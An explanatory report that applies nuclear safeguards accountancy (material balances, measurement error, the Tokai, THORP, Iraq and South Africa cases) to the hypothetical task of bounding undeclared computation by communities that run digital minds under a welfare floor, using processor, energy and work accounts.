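# Using hardware, energy and heat accounts to bound undeclared computation by self-governing communities

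## Why can inspecting declared workloads not show that nothing else is running?

Physical accounting of computation estimates, from outside, how much work a set of computers could have done. The accountant counts the processors, meters the electricity going in and the heat coming out, and logs the hours the machines ran. Researchers have begun to develop such accounts so that states could check one another's compliance with agreements on artificial intelligence (AI). In a hypothetical world where self-governing communities run digital minds, the same accounts might show whether a community runs more than it admits to.

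We assume that the welfare of digital minds, which are minds that run as computations, counts. In our scenario, many communities own and run their own computers and disagree about how to live, but all have accepted one rule, a welfare floor. This is the minimum standard of treatment that every community owes to the minds it runs. To check that communities meet it, a verifier has each one submit a declaration, which lists the workloads on its machines, and inspectors examine what is on the list. A workload is a program, or a group of programs, running for one purpose. The verifier doesn't watch everything because constant monitoring would leave the communities little self-government.

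No such regime exists, so the evidence on whether the scheme could work comes from other fields. Nuclear inspectors have decades of practice in accounting for uranium and plutonium, AI researchers have started to test what a computer's power draw reveals about its activity, and physicists have worked out which limits on computing apply to every machine. Nobody knows whether present-day AI systems have a welfare to protect. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, the philosophers Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think it is not obvious that current systems are conscious to any degree.

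### Where the setting comes from

The political half of the picture comes mostly from Scott Alexander's essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). Alexander imagines a newly discovered chain of islands where any group of like-minded people may start a colony under its own charter, however strict or permissive. A thin central government, UniGov, prevents wars between colonies and stops them from polluting one another or sending one another unwanted broadcasts. It also intervenes within colonies to guarantee that anyone may leave, and it pays the fare. Because children may be too young or too indoctrinated to know they can leave, UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a representative to teach every child about the other colonies and how to get out. Alexander notes that Robert Nozick had proposed something similar as a libertarian utopia, and he does not offer the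 archipelago as a practical solution to present problems.

A welfare floor for digital minds would be a third rule that reaches inside communities, and it would be harder to enforce than UniGov's protection of children. That protection works only if UniGov's representative meets every child, and children are hard to hide because they eat, make noise and have neighbours. A program running on a machine in a locked room is easier to hide, and the representative could not teach a mind how to leave if it appeared on no list.

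Concern about mistreating such minds has a separate history. Nick Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). The reference entry *Malignant AI failure mode* describes it as one of three ways Bostrom says a project to build superintelligent AI could end in catastrophe. In this one, the project mistreats computational processes that matter morally. Bostrom's cases concern minds that arise inside an AI's own thinking, but later writers use the term more widely. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, which discusses Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025), Rourke applies it to the abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds generally.

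Bostrom and Shulman, who put their propositions forward very tentatively, suggest that someone could create, imprison, copy or severely mistreat a digital mind invisibly inside a computer. They conclude that society needs to be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such minds, including privately owned computers, and that it may need a counterpart to child protective services. They also hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much conscious experience as one. If so, a hidden duplicate of a workload that has already passed inspection is another mind to which the floor applies.

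Bostrom and Shulman suggest a way to protect privacy under such extensive monitoring. The inspector could itself be a digital mind with full access to the machine, which reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of everything else. Its source code could be open so that all parties could check how it works. If this were feasible, a verifier could inspect as thoroughly as it wished while exposing few secrets. The question would then be what even a perfect inspection could establish.

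### Ten workloads and an eleventh

Suppose a community declares ten workloads and secretly runs an eleventh in another building. Inspectors examine the ten with full access and without error, and all ten meet the welfare floor. The eleventh does not, but the inspectors miss it because they examine only declared workloads.

Nuclear inspectors call a declaration correct if everything it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. This community's declaration is correct but incomplete.

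Inspecting the ten declared workloads more carefully does not show whether there is an eleventh. If the verifier initially gave a one-in-five chance that an eleventh existed, the odds were one to four. The ten then pass inspection. That result is equally likely whether or not there is an eleventh, because the inspectors looked only at the ten and the eleventh did not affect them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the result's likelihood with an eleventh workload to its likelihood without one. That ratio is one, so the odds stay at one to four. Random checks do not help either, because a sample drawn from the declaration cannot include an undeclared workload.

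The community decides which workloads to declare, so one that meant to mistreat a mind would leave that mind off the list and present ten exemplary workloads. Its inspection record would look the same as an honest community's. Good treatment of the ten declared minds may be some evidence about the people who run them if nobody has a motive to cheat, but inspectors can't assume that.

The fullest recent treatment of the general problem is a working paper from the research organisation RAND. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the party under inspection the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier, and they divide the Verifier's job in two. It has to confirm that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules, and it has to confirm that there are no undeclared uses. They add that a Prover who wants to avoid being caught will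 pick whichever part of the job the Verifier does worst. Some invented figures show the consequence. If inspectors would catch 99 in 100 violations among declared workloads but only 5 in 100 elsewhere, a determined violator goes elsewhere, and the chance of catching it is 5 per cent. Improving the 99 to 100 changes nothing. (The rule of thumb breaks down, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, for a Prover that spreads small violations over several hiding places so that they add up.)

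The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear programmes, and one of its training lectures links correctness to assurance that nobody has diverted declared nuclear material, and completeness to assurance that no undeclared material or activity exists. The IAEA's safeguards glossary explains that a state under a comprehensive safeguards agreement accepts inspection of all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, but inspectors may not be able to confirm that the state has declared all of it. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency concluded for 2024 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For 61 others that had accepted the same extended inspection rights, it could conclude this only of the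 declared material, because it was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed. The narrower conclusion is not a finding of wrongdoing by those 61 states.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that early nuclear inspections, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection, and that failure led governments to strengthen the system greatly. The stronger system has had no known major failures since, though there have been few serious attempts to evade it.

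### What a hidden program needs

If a community declares ten workloads and secretly runs an eleventh, inspecting the ten will not reveal it. The eleventh may also have no visible effect outside the community, since a mind can suffer in a computer that sends nothing out, whereas a secret factory has to ship its goods. But the computer still needs electricity and a way to get rid of its heat. If a verifier can measure these from outside, it has evidence that does not depend on what the community declared. This report examines whether such measurements could set an upper limit on undeclared computation.

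A processor is a chip that carries out calculations. Engineers rate its speed in operations per second, where an operation is one elementary arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A joule is a unit of energy, about the amount needed to lift a small apple by one metre. A watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second, so a 2,000-watt kettle uses 2,000 joules every second. Almost all the electrical energy that enters a processor leaves it as heat, so a building full of computers needs cooling roughly in proportion to the power it draws.

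Capacity is the most operations that a set of processors could perform in a given period. Take a community with 1,000 processors, each able to perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second (a million billion) and each drawing 1,000 watts at full load. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the capacity for one day is

1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

At full load the processors draw a million watts between them, and over the day they turn about 86 billion joules into heat. Now suppose that the verifier can establish that the declared workloads used 7.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Write *C* for the capacity, *D* for the declared and confirmed operations and *U* for everything undeclared on those machines. Then

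*U* ≤ *C* − *D* = 0.84 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations,

which is what 97 of the processors could do if they ran flat out all day.

Unlike ten passed inspections, the remainder limits how much undeclared computation these machines could have done. An eleventh workload has to fit within it, however well the community hides the program, and the more of the machines' capacity the confirmed work uses, the less room there is. The remainder is only an upper limit, because those 97 processors' worth of operations may have been a secret workload, or the machines may have been idle for part of the day, and the verifier cannot tell which from the subtraction. The limit also depends on *C* and *D* being right. Undercounting processors makes *C* too small, and overstating the declared work makes *D* too large. Either error would lead the verifier to underestimate how much undeclared computation was possible.

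Baker and colleagues base their scheme on this kind of accounting, applied to AI chips. They considered accounting for electrical power instead, and noted that power has broader uses than AI chips do. Their plan still uses power meters to estimate how much computing a known site has done, which the Verifier then compares with the total of the declared work. They state the scheme's scope as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Below that scale, they expect that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error. They also say that many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet or have not faced a serious attempt to defeat them. Whether a margin of that size is tolerable depends on how much computation one mind needs, and there is no particular reason to expect a threshold chosen for training frontier AI models to suit a welfare floor.

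### Three places to look

Undeclared computation could be in one of three places, and a measurement that works in one of them may be useless in another.

The undeclared computation could be running on machines that the verifier does not know about, such as the one in the basement or what Baker and colleagues describe as a large, decentralised collection of chips, spread over many sites. The inequality above does not cover these machines, since *C* includes only the processors that the verifier has counted. The energy account of the known data centre would balance exactly even if the basement drew its power through a different cable. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence about where processors go after they leave the factory, or about power and heat in places where nobody has declared a computer.

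The community might also run an undeclared workload on declared processors, either at night or by giving it a share of every processor all day. Subtracting declared use from the total can expose this, because the hidden program draws on the same limited operations and electricity as the declared programs. To hide it, the community would have to overstate the declared work or persuade the verifier that busy machines were idle.

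Undeclared computation is hardest to find inside a declared workload. A community might declare a weather model, or a single contented digital mind, without knowing that the program contains another mind. A reference entry on mind crime by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others lists several ways this could happen. An AI that has to predict human behaviour might model a person in so much detail that the model is itself a person, an AI that simulates other civilisations might fill them with conscious inhabitants, and parts of a larger system might be minds in their own right. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of a digital actor who plays a suffering character. They see nothing wrong with the performance itself, but a "method" actor might create an inner model of the character that really suffers, even though the actor does not.

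Accounts of power and processor time cannot reveal a mind of this kind. Its operations are already counted in the declared workload, *D*, so the accounts balance whether or not it is there. Finding it takes someone who can open the program and understand what it computes, such as the forgetful inspector that Bostrom and Shulman imagine. They also warn that wider use of cryptography could make some things in the digital realm easier to hide. Physical measurement can show only that the inner mind uses no more operations than the workload that contains it.

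## How does nuclear material accountancy detect missing or undeclared material?

Nuclear inspectors also start from the inspected party's own list. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sends the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material and then reports every later change, and inspectors check those reports against what they can count and measure. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares this to financial accounting and stock control, but describes vast differences. One is that a bank balance is exact to the penny, whereas nobody can measure exactly how much plutonium is in a tank of acid. A balance sheet for computation would have the same problem, because its meters would also be inexact.

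Reprocessing plants are the hardest plants to account for. They dissolve spent reactor fuel in acid and extract the plutonium that formed while the fuel was in the reactor. The separated plutonium can be used directly in a weapon or made into new fuel. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's (2026) public accounts for 2025 track its path into fuel, with separate entries for the plutonium that reprocessing plants recover, fuel factories take into their process, and reactors load and irradiate.

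### Closing the balance

The state and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divide nuclear sites into material balance areas. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines these as areas where it is possible to measure every transfer in or out and, when necessary, to determine the stock inside. An area may be a whole plant or part of one. Material is measured at key measurement points, such as the tank where it arrives, the exit and the storeroom. The operator records each transfer and, normally once a year, takes a physical inventory by clearing out the process as far as possible and measuring everything on hand.

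The operator can then close the balance:

*MUF* = (*PB* + *X* − *Y*) − *PE*

*MUF* stands for material unaccounted for. *PB* is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, *X* is the sum of increases during it, *Y* is the sum of decreases, and *PE* is the physical inventory at the end. The sum in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 8,000 kg and finishes with a measured 280 kg. Its MUF is (300 + 8,000 − 8,000) − 280 = 20 kg, an apparent loss. A negative MUF would be an apparent gain.

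When material comes in whole items, MUF should be zero. Fuel for a power reactor arrives in assemblies, which are bundles of sealed rods that inspectors can count and identify. If the books list 157 assemblies and the inspectors count 156, measurement error can't explain the difference, so either somebody has made a clerical mistake or an assembly is missing.

In a plant that handles material in bulk, as a liquid, powder or gas, MUF is practically never zero, because every figure in the equation comes from weighing, sampling and chemical analysis, which are all slightly inaccurate. *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005*, by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, shows a reprocessing plant at Tokai with 0.6 kg more plutonium than it should have had. CNIC attributed the surplus to the limits of the accounting system.

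Material also sticks to equipment. At a separate fuel factory in Tokai, plutonium dust had collected inside 17 glove boxes (sealed cabinets in which staff handle the material), according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). By 1994 the factory's MUF had grown to about 69 kg. The operator had an instrument that measured the dust in place, but *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) puts the overall uncertainty at about 15 per cent, or more than 10 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so it could not rule out that somebody had taken that much, even if nearly all the missing plutonium was dust. The operator resisted cutting the boxes open until a campaign group publicised the discrepancy in 1994. It then spent $100 million on removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and brought the MUF below 10 kg by November 1996.

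The operator does most of the measuring, and the operator may be the one cheating, so inspectors audit the books and remeasure a sample of the containers. The IAEA's basic formula for the size of the sample is

*n* = *N*(1 − β<sup>1/*D*</sup>).

Here *N* is the number of containers, β is the agency's accepted chance of missing a diversion, and *D* is the fewest containers a cheat would have to empty to get the amount in question. If there are 100 containers of 2 kg each, a cheat who wants 8 kg must empty at least four. To keep the chance of missing all four to 5 per cent, inspectors have to check 100 × (1 − 0.05<sup>1/4</sup>) containers, which rounds up to 53. A cheat might instead take a little from every container, so the agency divides the sample between quick checks for empty containers and precise measurements that can reveal small shortages.

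Remeasuring catches an operator whose records are false, but not one who removes plutonium and truthfully records that less is present. That loss becomes part of the declared MUF, and the operator hopes that everyone will blame measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF". An operator can also shrink a suspicious MUF by overstating how much plutonium left with the waste, if nobody verifies the waste.

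### How large a loss can the account reveal?

Whether a MUF of 20 kg is alarming depends on how far MUF strays from zero when nothing is missing. The usual measure is sigma MUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone gives to MUF. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* derives it by treating each measured quantity as the true quantity multiplied by (1 + *R* + *S*). *R* is a random error, which changes from one measurement to the next, and *S* is a systematic error, such as that of a badly calibrated scale, which stays the same. If these errors have standard deviations of δ<sub>R</sub> and δ<sub>S</sub>, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a measured quantity *Q* is

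σ<sub>Q</sub><sup>2</sup> = *Q*<sup>2</sup>(δ<sub>R</sub><sup>2</sup> + δ<sub>S</sub><sup>2</sup>).

The variances of independent errors add up, even where the quantities themselves are subtracted, so

σ<sub>MUF</sub><sup>2</sup> = σ<sub>PB</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>X</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>Y</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>PE</sub><sup>2</sup> − 2 · *PB* · *PE* · δ<sub>S</sub><sup>2</sup>.

The last term appears because the same instruments measure the opening and closing inventories. A scale that reads 1 per cent high does so both times, so most of that error cancels if the two inventories are about the same size.

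Suppose the plant in the example measures its receipts to within 0.8 per cent and its shipments to within 0.6 per cent (one standard deviation each). These errors are 64 kg and 48 kg, and they combine to give a sigma of 80 kg, the square root of 64<sup>2</sup> + 48<sup>2</sup>. The inventories are too small to make much difference. This sigma is 1 per cent of the 8,000 kg that pass through the plant, which is what the IAEA expects for plutonium reprocessing. It expects 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment plants and 25 per cent for separate waste stores.

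Measuring more often reduces only the random part of the error. Suppose the plant measures its 8,000 kg in 100 batches of 80 kg, with an error of 1 per cent on each. If the errors are random, they partly cancel out and the total is off by about 8 kg. If they are systematic, they all go in the same direction and the total is off by 80 kg.

To test for a loss, inspectors assume that nothing is missing and set an alarm level that measurement error would seldom exceed. In a normal distribution, 5 per cent of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. An alarm level of 1.645 × 80 = 132 kg therefore produces a false alarm in one year out of twenty, and a MUF of 20 kg is nowhere near it. A real loss shifts the whole distribution upwards by the amount taken. For the alarm to go off 95 times in 100, the centre of the shifted distribution has to lie another 1.645 standard deviations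 above the alarm level. The smallest loss that meets both requirements is

(1.645 + 1.645) × σ<sub>MUF</sub> = 3.29 × 80 kg = 263 kg.

Smaller losses may still set off the alarm, but less reliably:

| Plutonium taken in the year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

The IAEA designs its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In the example, one sigma is ten significant quantities, and a loss must reach about 33 significant quantities before the account reliably reveals it. Taking 8 kg of plutonium, enough for one bomb, raises the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to 6 per cent.

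Real plants of this size have the same problem. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) reports a calculation that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made in 1990 for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. Miller multiplied 3.29 by a 1 per cent error and by the plant's throughput to get a detection threshold of 246 kg, which implies a throughput of just under 7,500 kg a year. Measurement has not improved enough to solve the problem. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the former head of the IAEA's Rokkasho project acknowledged in 2006 that an error of 0.7 or 0.8 per cent would still leave the agency far from its goal. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year would need an error of about 0.03 per cent to bring the threshold down to 8 kg.

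Inspectors could lower the alarm level instead, but they would then accuse more innocent operators. False alarms interrupt production, and operators who get too many may ignore the system or switch it off. The IAEA's glossary gives 1 per cent as a typical false-alarm rate for such tests, and at that rate the threshold in the example rises to 318 kg. Lyman, however, argues that people should accept more false alarms where plutonium is at stake, since they put up with strict airport screening after the attacks of September 2001. He also objects that the agency responded to the gap by adopting a relaxed goal based on what measurement could achieve and later dropping that goal, which he thinks may have hidden how poor the accounts were.

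Some critics think even 8 kg is too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reprints estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a highly capable designer needs 3 kg of plutonium for a 20-kiloton weapon and an unskilled one needs 6 kg. The IAEA's figure is higher partly because it allows for losses in manufacturing. At 3 kg per bomb, one sigma in the example would be enough plutonium for nearly 27 bombs instead of ten.

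### Frequent balances, seals and design checks

The IAEA also sets goals for how quickly a diversion should be detected, because an alarm is of little use after the bomb is finished. It estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn pure plutonium compounds into weapon parts in one to three weeks. The same step would take one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The traditional goals for detecting a sudden diversion roughly follow these estimates, at one month for separated plutonium, three months for spent fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium.

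An annual balance is too slow for the shorter goals, and more frequent balances help detect sudden theft. The plant in the example handles about 154 kg of plutonium a week, and 1 per cent of that is 1.5 kg. Leaving aside errors in the inventories, the threshold for a weekly balance is about 5 kg, so a theft of 8 kg in one week would very probably set off the alarm. But a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to use instruments to estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the process runs, a method known as near-real-time accountancy. One such system of instruments at Rokkasho reportedly had an error of 6 per cent. Weekly tests at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would also produce two or three false alarms a year.

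Frequent balances do not help against slow theft. Eight kilograms over a year is 0.15 kg a week, a tenth of the standard deviation of a weekly balance. The statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech, cited by Sandia National Laboratories, found that when losses are spread over many periods in a pattern inspectors do not know, no way of combining the short balances gives a better chance of detection than one balance over the whole time, at a fixed false-alarm rate. Dividing a plant into smaller areas can help inspectors find where and when a loss occurred, but it makes a slow loss no easier to detect and sometimes makes it harder.

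The IAEA therefore adds measures that do not depend on weighing. A seal on a tank shows whether anybody has opened it since the last visit, and a camera over a spent-fuel pool records any assembly that leaves. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that many parts of a reprocessing plant are a tangle of pipes, valves, pumps and tanks that neither seals nor cameras can monitor.

Inspectors also check the design of the plant. A state must send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build, and must report relevant changes for as long as the plant exists. The agency uses this information to choose the balance areas and measurement points, then verifies on site that the building matches the drawings. Without this check, plutonium could leave through a pipe missing from the drawings even if the balance were perfect for every pipe shown. States sometimes resist these checks because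 designs are commercially valuable. In 2004, inspectors found large parts of Brazil's Resende enrichment plant hidden behind walls and coverings, and Brazil let them in only after the two sides reached an agreement later that year.

These extra measures make the gap between 263 kg and 8 kg less serious than it looks, because a thief has to get the plutonium out of the building as well as keep the loss within the measurement error. It is hard to say how much less serious, because accountancy yields a detection probability that anyone can recalculate, while no comparable figure exists for a mixture of seals, cameras and surprise visits. Kuperman and colleagues also reported in 2014 that Japan and the agency had not yet introduced some of the extra inspections that the former project head had recommended for Rokkasho.

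### Tokai and THORP

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have. The ministry responsible denied that anyone could have removed it illicitly, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). The shortfall was nearly 3 per cent of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted in that time, or about 25 significant quantities.

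The 206 kg was the running total over 25 years of shipper/receiver differences, the gaps between what the sender states and what the receiver measures, so it was not strictly MUF. Nobody can weigh the plutonium in spent fuel before a plant dissolves it, so the sender's figure is an estimate of how much formed in the reactor.

In April 2003 the government cut the unexplained amount to 59 kg, which is still about seven significant quantities. It calculated that 106 kg had gone out with liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed into americium, and 12 kg had stayed in the fuel's metal tubes. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the ministry blamed a computational error and the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium forms in a reactor. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, since plutonium in waste and old fuel tubes is hard to measure.

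The IAEA had said in January that it was confident nobody had diverted any material. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency expected the corrected amounts to agree with its own verification data, and it had arranged in 1996 to take random samples of the liquid waste. This independent evidence matters because careless measurement of waste and years of small thefts written off as waste would both produce a shortfall like Tokai's, and the totals alone do not distinguish them.

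THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England, did lose material, though by accident. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel leaked from a pipe leading to one of the two tanks in which the plant measured incoming material, and collected inside the plant. Lyman reports that it contained an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. Nobody noticed for eight months. Several safety detectors were not working, and the first sign of trouble came from the accounts, when the plant's safeguards staff spotted an odd shipper/receiver difference in March 2005. It took another month to confirm the leak.

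Accountancy revealed the leak at THORP when other instruments had failed, but it took eight months, well beyond even the three months that the IAEA's goals allow for spent fuel. In a 2001 joint paper with Euratom, the European safeguards agency, the operator had told an IAEA symposium that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational at the plant. After the leak, the operator said that its accounting system provided overall balances and was never meant to track material in anything close to real time. Euratom, which had access to the operator's accounts and ran its own statistical tests, had not raised the alarm either.

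### Material that never entered the accounts

Unlike the plutonium at Tokai and THORP, Iraq's secret uranium was never entered in the accounts. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly verified Iraq's declared material, which was mainly reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and found it all there. Meanwhile, Iraq was building undeclared enrichment plants at other sites and doing related work in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not visit. UN inspectors uncovered the extent of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Because the secret uranium was missing from all four terms of the balance, it did not affect MUF.

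The IAEA already had the right and the duty to look beyond what a state declared. In 1993 it started Programme 93+2, a set of reforms to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. The agency could make some of these reforms under its existing authority, but others required states to grant it additional rights, so in 1997 its board approved a model agreement for this purpose, the Additional Protocol.

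A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more than its stocks, including its uranium mines, its ore-processing plants and some trade in uranium that is not yet pure enough for ordinary safeguards. The agency also gains "complementary access", which lets inspectors visit additional places to check that nothing undeclared is there. They can wipe surfaces and have a laboratory test the samples for traces of nuclear material, which may show how a room has been used.

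The agency then evaluates the state as a whole. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how analysts compare the state's reports with inspectors' findings and other sources, such as news reports, scientific papers and information from other governments. An internal database collects articles on nuclear topics twice a day, and analysts check each entry by hand. They also work out the routes by which the state could get material for a weapon. One route in the IAEA's glossary starts with diverting declared spent fuel, continues with secretly reprocessing it at a declared plant, and ends with turning the plutonium into metal at an undeclared site. Because every step in such a route is necessary, inspectors can detect the attempt by noticing any one of them.

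The accounts also matter in a search for hidden plants, because a state that cannot take much from its declared stocks without risking an alarm has to mine or import uranium in secret and process it in secret. Each extra step is another chance for somebody to notice. However, once the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities, it may check some of that state's declared plants less intensively. Kuperman and colleagues object that this relies on the agency being able to find every clandestine plant, and on nobody sending diverted material to a second country for processing.

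Their doubts have some support from within the agency. According to Lyman, its director of safeguards conceded that the Additional Protocol could not ensure that the agency would discover all undeclared activities at undeclared places. In its glossary, the agency likewise promises "credible" assurance and says that absolute assurance is not possible. It promises less when a state does not apply the protocol. In August 2012, the agency reported that Iran had not diverted declared material from its declared sites, but that the agency could give no credible assurance about undeclared material, in part because Iran was not implementing the protocol.

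In South Africa, inspectors faced a different problem because they arrived after the secret work had ended. The country joined the NPT in 1991 and declared its nuclear material, including highly enriched uranium. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The IAEA needed to know whether the declared uranium was all that South Africa had ever enriched. The agency had no verified opening inventory (*PB* in the equation), so it had to reconstruct past production from the records of the pilot enrichment plant at Valindaba.

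Enrichment sorts uranium into a small product rich in uranium-235 and a large residue, called tails, that is poor in it. The process creates no uranium-235, so the amount that went into the plant should equal the amount in the product plus the amount in the tails. Suppose, with invented figures, that records show 100 tonnes of natural uranium going in. Natural uranium is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, so the plant received 711 kg of it. If the state declares 400 kg of product at 90 per cent, which contains 360 kg of uranium-235, the other 351 kg should be in the 99.6 tonnes of tails, at a concentration of 0.352 per cent. If inspectors find 0.30 per cent instead, about 52 kg is missing, or two significant quantities. A small error in measuring the tails would produce the same apparent shortfall, so the inspectors' conclusion depends heavily on the accuracy of that measurement.

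The agency's first calculations for the South African plant showed an apparent discrepancy. Its inspectors went back through the operating records and examined the tails with South African help. In 1993 the agency concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was consistent with what South Africa had declared, allowing for the uncertainties in such old data.

That result was possible largely because the government wanted inspectors to succeed and had kept detailed records. Even willing governments can find it hard to reconstruct past production. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, found that the United States might have to raise its estimate of how much plutonium it had made, because newer measurements, not yet included in the national database, showed more of it in waste. Reconstruction also tests only the plants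 that inspectors know about. If South Africa had run a second enrichment plant on uranium that appeared in no records, the uranium-235 at Valindaba would still have balanced.

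## What would a balance sheet for computation contain?

Nuclear accountancy works because the material persists. A kilogram of plutonium that entered a plant last year is still there unless somebody moved it, apart from a small and predictable loss to decay, so inspectors can measure it months later. A verifier could account for some of what a computer site contains in the same way. Inspectors can count processors as whole items, like fuel assemblies. Energy is conserved, so the energy that enters a site as electricity must either leave, mostly as heat, or remain there in a battery or a tank of warm water.

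A processor that stands idle for an hour cannot save that hour's operations for later. Finished work may leave no output to inspect, because the owner can delete it and some programs never produce any. South Africa's enrichment plant left tails from which inspectors could work out past production, but a computer leaves only heat, which soon disperses. Unlike plutonium, the results of computation are also easy to copy, so Baker and colleagues point out that a Prover could claim to have run the same workload more often than it did.

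The nuclear equation therefore has no direct counterpart for computation. There is no closing inventory of operations to compare with the books. The verifier has to use meter readings and logs recorded during a period to estimate how many operations were possible and how many of them the declared work used. If the meters were off for a month, no later inspection can replace the missing readings.

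A large remainder is also less alarming than a large MUF. Capacity minus declared work is well above zero even at an honest site, because no site runs at full speed all the time.

### An example site

The calculations from here on use one invented site. It has an electricity supply of 100 megawatts (MW, or million watts) and 100,000 declared processors. Each processor draws 700 watts at full load and can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

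All the processors together draw 70 MW at full load. The other 30 MW is available for cooling, network equipment and electrical losses, but the verifier can't assume that it all goes there, since 30 MW would run nearly 43,000 more processors of the same type if they needed no extra cooling. The capacity of the declared processors for one day is

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

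Counting in processor-days is often easier. One processor-day is the work one processor can do in a day at full speed, so the site's daily capacity is 100,000 processor-days.

### Three accounts

The account for processors is closest to the nuclear original:

*missing processors* = *opening stock* + *acquired* − *retired* − *present*

Suppose the site began the year with 98,000 processors, bought 5,000 and scrapped 3,000, so its books show 100,000. If inspectors count 99,960, then 40 are missing, and measurement error cannot explain the gap. Somebody may have thrown away 40 broken processors without recording it, or 40 working ones may be running at an undeclared site.

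As with Iraq's secret uranium, the account still balances if hidden processors were never recorded, so it needs a reliable opening stock. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest locating AI chips at one point in time, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories that make them, and then keeping them under observation.

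The account for energy covers everything inside a boundary around the site:

*energy unaccounted for* = *inflow* + *generation* − *outflow* − *change in storage*

Inflow is the electricity that arrives by cable, and generation is the electricity the site makes itself. Outflow is mainly the heat that the cooling system removes. Inflow plus generation, minus outflow and any energy added to storage, should equal zero apart from measurement error. Suppose that in one day the site takes 1,440 megawatt-hours (MWh) from the grid, an average of 60 MW, makes 30 MWh with its own generators and adds 10 MWh to its batteries. Then 1,460 MWh should come out as heat. If inspectors measure 1,480 MWh, the balance is −20 MWh. Either the heat measurement is about 1.4 per cent too high, or electricity is entering by an unmetered route. Twenty megawatt-hours a day would run about 1,190 of the site's processors.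 Baker and colleagues note that inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and could compare the metered power with the site's cooling equipment and heat.

A balanced energy account does not show what the energy was used for, because a hidden program on a declared processor turns electricity into heat just as a declared one does.

The account for work deals with those hidden programs. It extends the subtraction of declared work from capacity by one term:

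*U* ≤ *C* − *D* − *I*

As before, *U* is undeclared computation, *C* is capacity and *D* is confirmed declared work. The new term, *I*, is the work the processors could have done in the time the community can show they were idle. The simplest way to prove that a processor was idle is to show that it had no power. Baker and colleagues propose putting electricity meters on the equipment that feeds each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to expose anyone who bypasses them.

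Suppose the meters show that 30,000 of the site's processors were off all day. A declared program ran on 60,000 others, and the remaining 10,000 were on but had no declared work. Programs rarely reach a processor's peak rate, because the processor spends part of its time waiting for data. If this program ran at 40 per cent of peak, its confirmed operations amount to 24,000 processor-days. The remainder is

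100,000 − 24,000 − 30,000 = 46,000 processor-days.

Of these, 10,000 come from the processors with no declared work. The other 36,000 come from the difference between the declared program's speed and the peak rate.

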